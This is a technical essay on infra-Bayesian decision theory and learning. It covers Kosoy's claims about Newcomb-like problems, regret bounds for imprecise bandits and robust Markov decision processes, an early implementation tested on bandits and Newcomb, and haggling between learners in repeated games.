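In her 2021 interview with Filan, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism solves the problems that updateless and functional decision theory were invented for, "or at least a very large class" of them, in a completely formal way. She later told Filan that the resulting behavior is more or less equivalent to functional decision theory.

The claim to be formal is well founded, because Kosoy, Appel and Gelb give definitions precise enough to prove theorems about, whereas Dai left M unspecified. The size of the class depends on the version. The surcausal version covers nearly every problem in which the environment depends on a policy, but it relies on a distinction that no agent could learn. Gelb's version suits a learner, but its guarantee applies only to pseudocausal problems and holds only in the long run.

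One commenter on the interview thought the failure with transparent boxes reflected a deeper limitation, that the theory deals with the statistics of an environment and not its internal workings. On this view, an agent following the theory looks for actions that seem good across the possible outcomes, whereas one following functional decision theory reasons about what logically causes its program to succeed. The commenter expected progress on Transparent Newcomb to require some form of logical uncertainty.

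Kosoy disagreed with this criticism. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis has a structure that mirrors the decision problem, so she expected the number of trials an agent needs to depend on how complicated the problem is. An agent that treated its environment as a black box and tried out policies would need far more trials. But she saw some truth in the criticism, because a learner's beliefs must take a form it can learn and can't simply be a given system of logical relationships.

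Both points seem right. The encoding of counterfactual mugging records how the prize depends on the forecast, so it contains more than a table of how policies have performed. But it doesn't record that the forecast is a computation of the agent's own choice. Physicalism adds beliefs about programs, and according to Kosoy this is enough for the agent to take one box in the simplest repeated case, much as the commenter expected.

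Kosoy has also leaned towards the view, which she calls debatable, that one shouldn't expect a learning agent to succeed when the problem isn't pseudocausal. A learner that sees something impossible under one of its hypotheses has to discard that hypothesis and act on the others. Suppose an agent believes the predictor is perfect and is disposed to take both boxes if B is full. It then considers a full box impossible, so if it ever saw one, it would drop its belief that the predictor is perfect and might well take both boxes based on its remaining hypotheses. Kosoy suspects that success in such problems can be proved impossible, but hasn't given a proof. Her opponent in that exchange expected more of learning agents.

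The exclusion matters even if no real predictor is perfect, because the repair by noise needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε, and not every problem repeats. Suppose Parfit's driver has a 1% chance of taking a refuser to the city by mistake. In a single episode, the encoded agent is still indifferent between paying and refusing, since each has a worst-case loss of about 0.99. The agent can't rely on later episodes either, because there are none if it dies in the desert.

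## Regret bounds and experiments

Even in a problem that repeats often enough, an agent must find a good hypothesis among many before acting on it. A regret bound limits how much reward the agent can lose during this search.

### Bandits with a credal set for each arm

In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees only what the chosen arm produces. Each arm normally has a fixed distribution of rewards. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives each arm a fixed credal set instead. In every round, Murphy can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, depending on the arm and everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know which set belongs to which arm.

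In one of Kosoy's examples, a city adjusts its traffic lights every day to reduce waiting times. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but they switch between the beach and the cinema for reasons the city can't predict, which may include the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the average total but not how the trips are split between the two destinations.

The benchmark is the reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew the credal sets. With H(x) for the credal set of arm x and r for the reward in a single round, the regret after N rounds is

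N × (max over x of min over μ in H(x) of E_μ[r]) − (the agent's expected total reward against the worst Murphy).

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), works as follows:

1. Start with all the hypotheses.
2. Among those that remain, pick the one whose best arm has the highest guaranteed reward.
3. Play that arm until its average outcome is precise enough to narrow down the hypotheses substantially.
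4. Discard the hypotheses that don't fit this average, and return to step 2.

The optimism in step 2 does little harm. If the arm delivers what the hypothesis guarantees, the agent loses nothing, and if it doesn't, the agent can soon rule the hypothesis out. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kosoy proves that the regret is at most about

R × (1/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C.

The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like 1/√N. The number of arms doesn't appear and can be infinite. The other quantities measure how hard the family of hypotheses is to learn:

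- D_Z is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, roughly the number of unknown parameters.
- D_W is the number of independent conditions that a hypothesis places on an arm's average outcome.
- C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward.
- S is the sine of an angle. The conditions confine the average outcome to a flat surface, such as a line or plane, that cuts through the space of all possible averages. S is small if the surface meets the edge of that space at a shallow angle, because a slight error about the surface's position then changes a lot about what Murphy can do.
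- R behaves like the condition number of a matrix. In Kosoy's example of a large R, nearly every arm gives almost the same results under all the hypotheses, so the agent learns little until it happens on nearly the right arm.

Kosoy also proves lower bounds, which hold for every algorithm. In one family of problems, regret is at least proportional to D_Z√N. In another, R is about N^(3/2) and regret grows in proportion to N, so no bound of this form could leave R out. She shows that the bound must depend on S too, but doesn't know whether it must depend on D_W.

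Regret grows only logarithmically with N if the hypotheses are far enough apart. When a false hypothesis guarantees at least as much as the true one but recommends an inferior arm, Kosoy requires the two hypotheses' credal sets for that arm to be at least a distance g apart, so that the agent soon notices the difference. The regret bound is then proportional to (ln N)/g.

All these upper bounds assume that hypotheses are equalities, such as "the average total is 0.6", rather than inequalities, such as "the average total is at least 0.6". With inequalities, learning can be much slower. Kosoy describes a family of such hypotheses in D dimensions where regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 21 this is N^0.9, close to the linear growth of an agent that doesn't learn.

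### Choosing between reward and information

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows any family of models that assign each action a credal set over observations. Several models can be true at once, since they may describe different aspects of the same environment. An agent with low regret under every model does at least about as well as the best guarantee provided by any true model.

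Their theory extends the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade and colleagues introduced for ordinary models. A good learner should either earn a high reward or find out something useful. The coefficient measures how much a learner can lose in a round while finding out very little.

Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate of the environment and p the probabilities with which it chooses its action a. Write V(M) for the highest reward that model M guarantees, and f(a) for the reward that the estimate predicts for a. Appel and Kosoy's "fuzzy" coefficient is

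dec_ε = min over p of max over w of E[V(M) − f(a)], subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here w assigns the models a total weight of at most 1. D measures how far the estimate's distributions are from the nearest ones that M allows. It is zero if M allows everything in the estimate, for example when the estimate gives heads a probability of 0.5 and M allows anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A model that is easy to tell apart from the estimate still counts, but with less weight. For example, a model whose squared distance is 2ε² can have a weight of one half.

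The agent chooses the p that achieves this minimum. Appel and Kosoy prove that its regret after T rounds is at most

2T × dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where dec_ε now stands for its value under the least favourable estimate. With probability 1 − δ, β limits the total error of the estimates, and α limits how much they overstate the rewards. Ordinary learning theory doesn't need a separate α, because accurate estimates can't overstate rewards by much. But suppose a true model says only that an arm pays at least 0.7. If the arm pays 0.8 and the agent keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction fits the model perfectly and is still too high.

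Appel and Kosoy produce the estimates by simulating a prediction market. Each model is a bettor with some wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's estimate. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept conflicting with a true model, its bettor would profit reliably and eventually own more than the total wealth. That is impossible, so the conflicts must be small in total. One extra bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than the market's estimate, which limits α in the same way.

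With this market, β = ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models. For a million models and δ = 0.001, β is about 21, regardless of how many rounds the agent plays.

The coefficient also separates learnable families from unlearnable ones. If dec_ε shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimates are good enough, regret grows like T raised to a power below 1. If dec_ε shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves such a rate. The bounds are less precise about the rate itself. For example, if dec_ε is proportional to √ε, regret grows at least like T^(1/2) and at most like T^(3/4), ignoring the contribution from estimation.

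Appel and Kosoy's main application is to *robust Markov decision processes*. The agent sees the state of the world and chooses an action, and Murphy then picks the distribution of the next state and reward from a credal set. Each episode lasts H steps. With n states, k actions and T episodes, they prove a regret bound of about H√(n³kT), assuming roughly that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). On the same reward scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only once T exceeds n⁷k, which is 40 million episodes with 10 states and 4 actions.

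The proof relies on very partial hypotheses. Each has a recommended action for each state and a lower bound on what that action achieves, and places no constraints on the other actions. Low regret on these hypotheses implies low regret on all robust Markov decision processes of this kind. The hypotheses are inequalities, so Kosoy's restriction to equalities isn't always necessary.

Neither algorithm is practical yet. IUCB has to search all the remaining hypotheses for the most optimistic one, and Kosoy's analysis leaves out computing time. Appel and Kosoy's agent has to solve the minimization above in every round. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) ways to assign an action to every state and step, so it can't compare policies one by one. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in time polynomial in the size of the problem.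 Such an algorithm exists for two-player games in which the learner sees its opponent's moves, but here the agent would have to see which distribution Murphy picked.

### Do the bounds cover predictors?

Both papers use credal sets, in which every distribution sums to 1. Gelb's encoding of a predictor uses supracontributions, where missing weight marks a contradiction, so the theorems don't apply to it directly.

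One can easily close part of the gap by adding an outcome called "contradiction", giving it a loss of 0, and assigning the missing weight to it. This turns a supracontribution into a credal set with the same worst-case loss for every policy. A correct predictor never produces this outcome, but its behaviour is still among Murphy's options, so the hypothesis remains true.

The result for robust Markov decision processes still wouldn't apply, because it assumes that the agent sees the state. In Gelb's encoding, the state includes the forecast, which the agent never sees. Leaving the forecast out of the state would let Murphy act as if Omega had foreseen refusal when the coin lands heads and payment when it lands tails. Paying in the counterfactual mugging would then have a worst-case loss of 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.995, compared with 0.990 for refusing, so the agent would refuse.

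The other obstacle is that these episodes start afresh. In Gelb's encoding, lost weight never comes back, so Murphy can make only a few false forecasts over a long run. If a contradiction gives zero loss only until the end of the episode, Murphy can make a false forecast every time. This does no harm with a fair coin, since the worst-case loss from paying is 0.5 either way. But if the coin lands tails 1% of the time, paying has a true loss of 0.01 and a worst-case loss of 0.980, which occurs when Murphy falsely forecasts refusal. A learner with low regret only has to match that worst-case loss on average, which it could do by paying in about 1% of episodes.

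Another approach avoids the encoding by treating a whole policy as an arm. Kosoy's setting already lets Murphy respond to the agent's chosen arm, so it covers a predictor that knows the policy. Her theorem can then handle repeated XOR blackmail. The arms are "pay if a letter comes" and "refuse", and each hypothesis fixes the probability of termites but leaves the letters unspecified, like Kosoy's earlier partial hypothesis for this problem. Always paying gives a lower expected reward than refusing guarantees, so a learner that satisfies the bound must eventually refuse in nearly every round.

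This approach requires the designer to specify how outcomes depend on policies. If each policy's result is a separate unknown, D_Z grows with the number of policies and the bound becomes useless. The agent still has to search for the best policy.

Neither paper proves that an agent choosing one action at a time can learn Gelb's predictor hypotheses from a broad class. Gelb's theorem under pseudocausality is about the best policy for an encoding the agent already has. A full result would also bound the regret of learning which encoding is true.

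### The first implementation

In a 2026 workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The agent considers a fixed grid of policies, some of them randomized, and computes each one's worst case over the corners of its belief set. It then samples an action from the policy with the best worst case and updates. As a check, they gave it a belief set with a single member, and its choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's in four two-armed bandits.

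One experiment on unknown odds uses two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of getting 1 can change every round, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Its expected reward is at most 0.3 per round below that of the better arm, whereas an agent that always picks arm 1 can fall 0.5 below.

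The Bayesian agents in this comparison start certain of one corner of the allowed range, so they are an easy baseline. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. They also stress that the agent doesn't learn here. It would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept doing better.

In a second bandit, the agent does have to learn which arm is which. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe, which is a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. Each agent's regret in the table is relative to the best policy for the true world.

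| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with the right prior and does far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, where the Bayesian acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, barely helps when the prior is wrong, and median regret is 595.2. When the world is usually safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution makes its median regret about a hundred times the Bayesian's.

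The comparison depends heavily on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. The regret figures imply a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, so in a risky world the trap loses 10 per pull on average. A Bayesian that knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid the trap from the start unless it was at least 96% sure the world was safe.

The Newcomb test uses $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the probability q with which the agent takes one box. If its accuracy is a, it predicts one-boxing with probability q(2a − 1) + (1 − a). The expected payoff is therefore

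10 × [q(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − q).

This rises with q if a is above 0.55 and falls if a is below it. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent correctly took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to find the predictor hypothesis among others. They note that there was nothing to learn. They didn't simulate any rival agents, but they accept that an EDT agent would also take one box, though in their view for the wrong reason. The test therefore confirms that the program optimizes correctly when payoffs depend on its policy, but an updateless EDT agent with the same information would make the same calculation.

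Small problems without a changing state are useful for checking the update rule and measuring how much caution reduces performance. They can't be used to test whether an agent would keep to a plan after an observation that makes it unattractive, because the agent sees nothing between the prediction and its choice. Testing that would require a problem such as counterfactual mugging or XOR blackmail, and the experiments include neither. Aryal and colleagues also say that their regret bounds remain linear.

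### Haggling between several learners

A worst-case guarantee can be disappointing when the environment contains other learners. Suppose two agents repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If an agent's only true hypothesis is that the other might do anything, its benchmark is the *maximin* payoff of 1, the most it can guarantee, which it does by defecting. Two agents that always defect therefore have no regret by this measure, although each would have gotten 2 per round if both had cooperated.

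To do better, an agent needs a more specific hypothesis that is also true of its opponent. Ordinary Bayesian learners have trouble finding one because they usually can't model an opponent as complex as themselves. *Fixed points in mortal population games* cites Foster and Young's theorem that rational players in a repeated game with uncertain payoffs almost always fail to learn each other's strategies.

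Kosoy's proposed solution is *haggling*, which *Infra-Bayesian haggling* develops from one of her drafts. Each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about which moves the others might make in each situation. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed payoff, breaking ties at random according to its prior, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. If the others make a move that the hypothesis excludes, the agent drops it and picks again. The list always includes "anything can happen", which no observation can refute.

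In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent begins by assuming that the other will cooperate while it defects, which would earn it 3 per round. Both therefore defect, and both assumptions fail. The agents then try hypotheses with slightly lower payoffs until both can get the payoffs they expect at the same time.

The agents still have to start cooperating at the same moment. The proposal relies on "password" hypotheses for this. Alice might suppose that if she plays a certain sequence of moves, Bob will then cooperate for as long as she does. Bob isn't checking for a password, but if he happens to finish one of his own at the same time, both begin to cooperate, and neither hypothesis ever fails. The passwords need to vary in length so that agents who start at different times can eventually finish together.

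The expected result is usually *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one agent without being worse for the other, but it doesn't have to be an even split. If Alice has fewer ambitious hypotheses than Bob, she lowers her demands sooner and may settle for less. If she has far fewer, she may fall back to the hypothesis that "anything can happen" and defect forever. Bob's best response is then to defect too.

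Only part of this has a proof. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, its payoff approaches at least what that hypothesis guarantees as the agent becomes more patient. That two such agents end up either near a Pareto-efficient outcome or with one of them at its maximin payoff is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. The setting is also restrictive:

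- The game repeats indefinitely, and each agent knows its own payoffs.
- Hypotheses specify which moves are possible but not how likely they are.
- Agents choose hypotheses optimistically, as in IUCB.
- An agent can always return to the starting state of a hypothesis. This rules out an opponent that responds to a single defection by defecting forever.
- The prior gives enough weight to passwords of many different lengths.

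The agents don't have to share a prior or a list of hypotheses, which is an advantage over methods that require every agent to use the same reflective oracle. But they find cooperation by trial and error, without working out how the other agent thinks, and this could take very long. With two options per move, there are about a million 20-move passwords, and trying them all would take over 20 million rounds. An agent may also use up some of the passwords it needs while its demands are still too high. With three or more players, some can form a coalition against the rest, which makes the outcome harder to predict.
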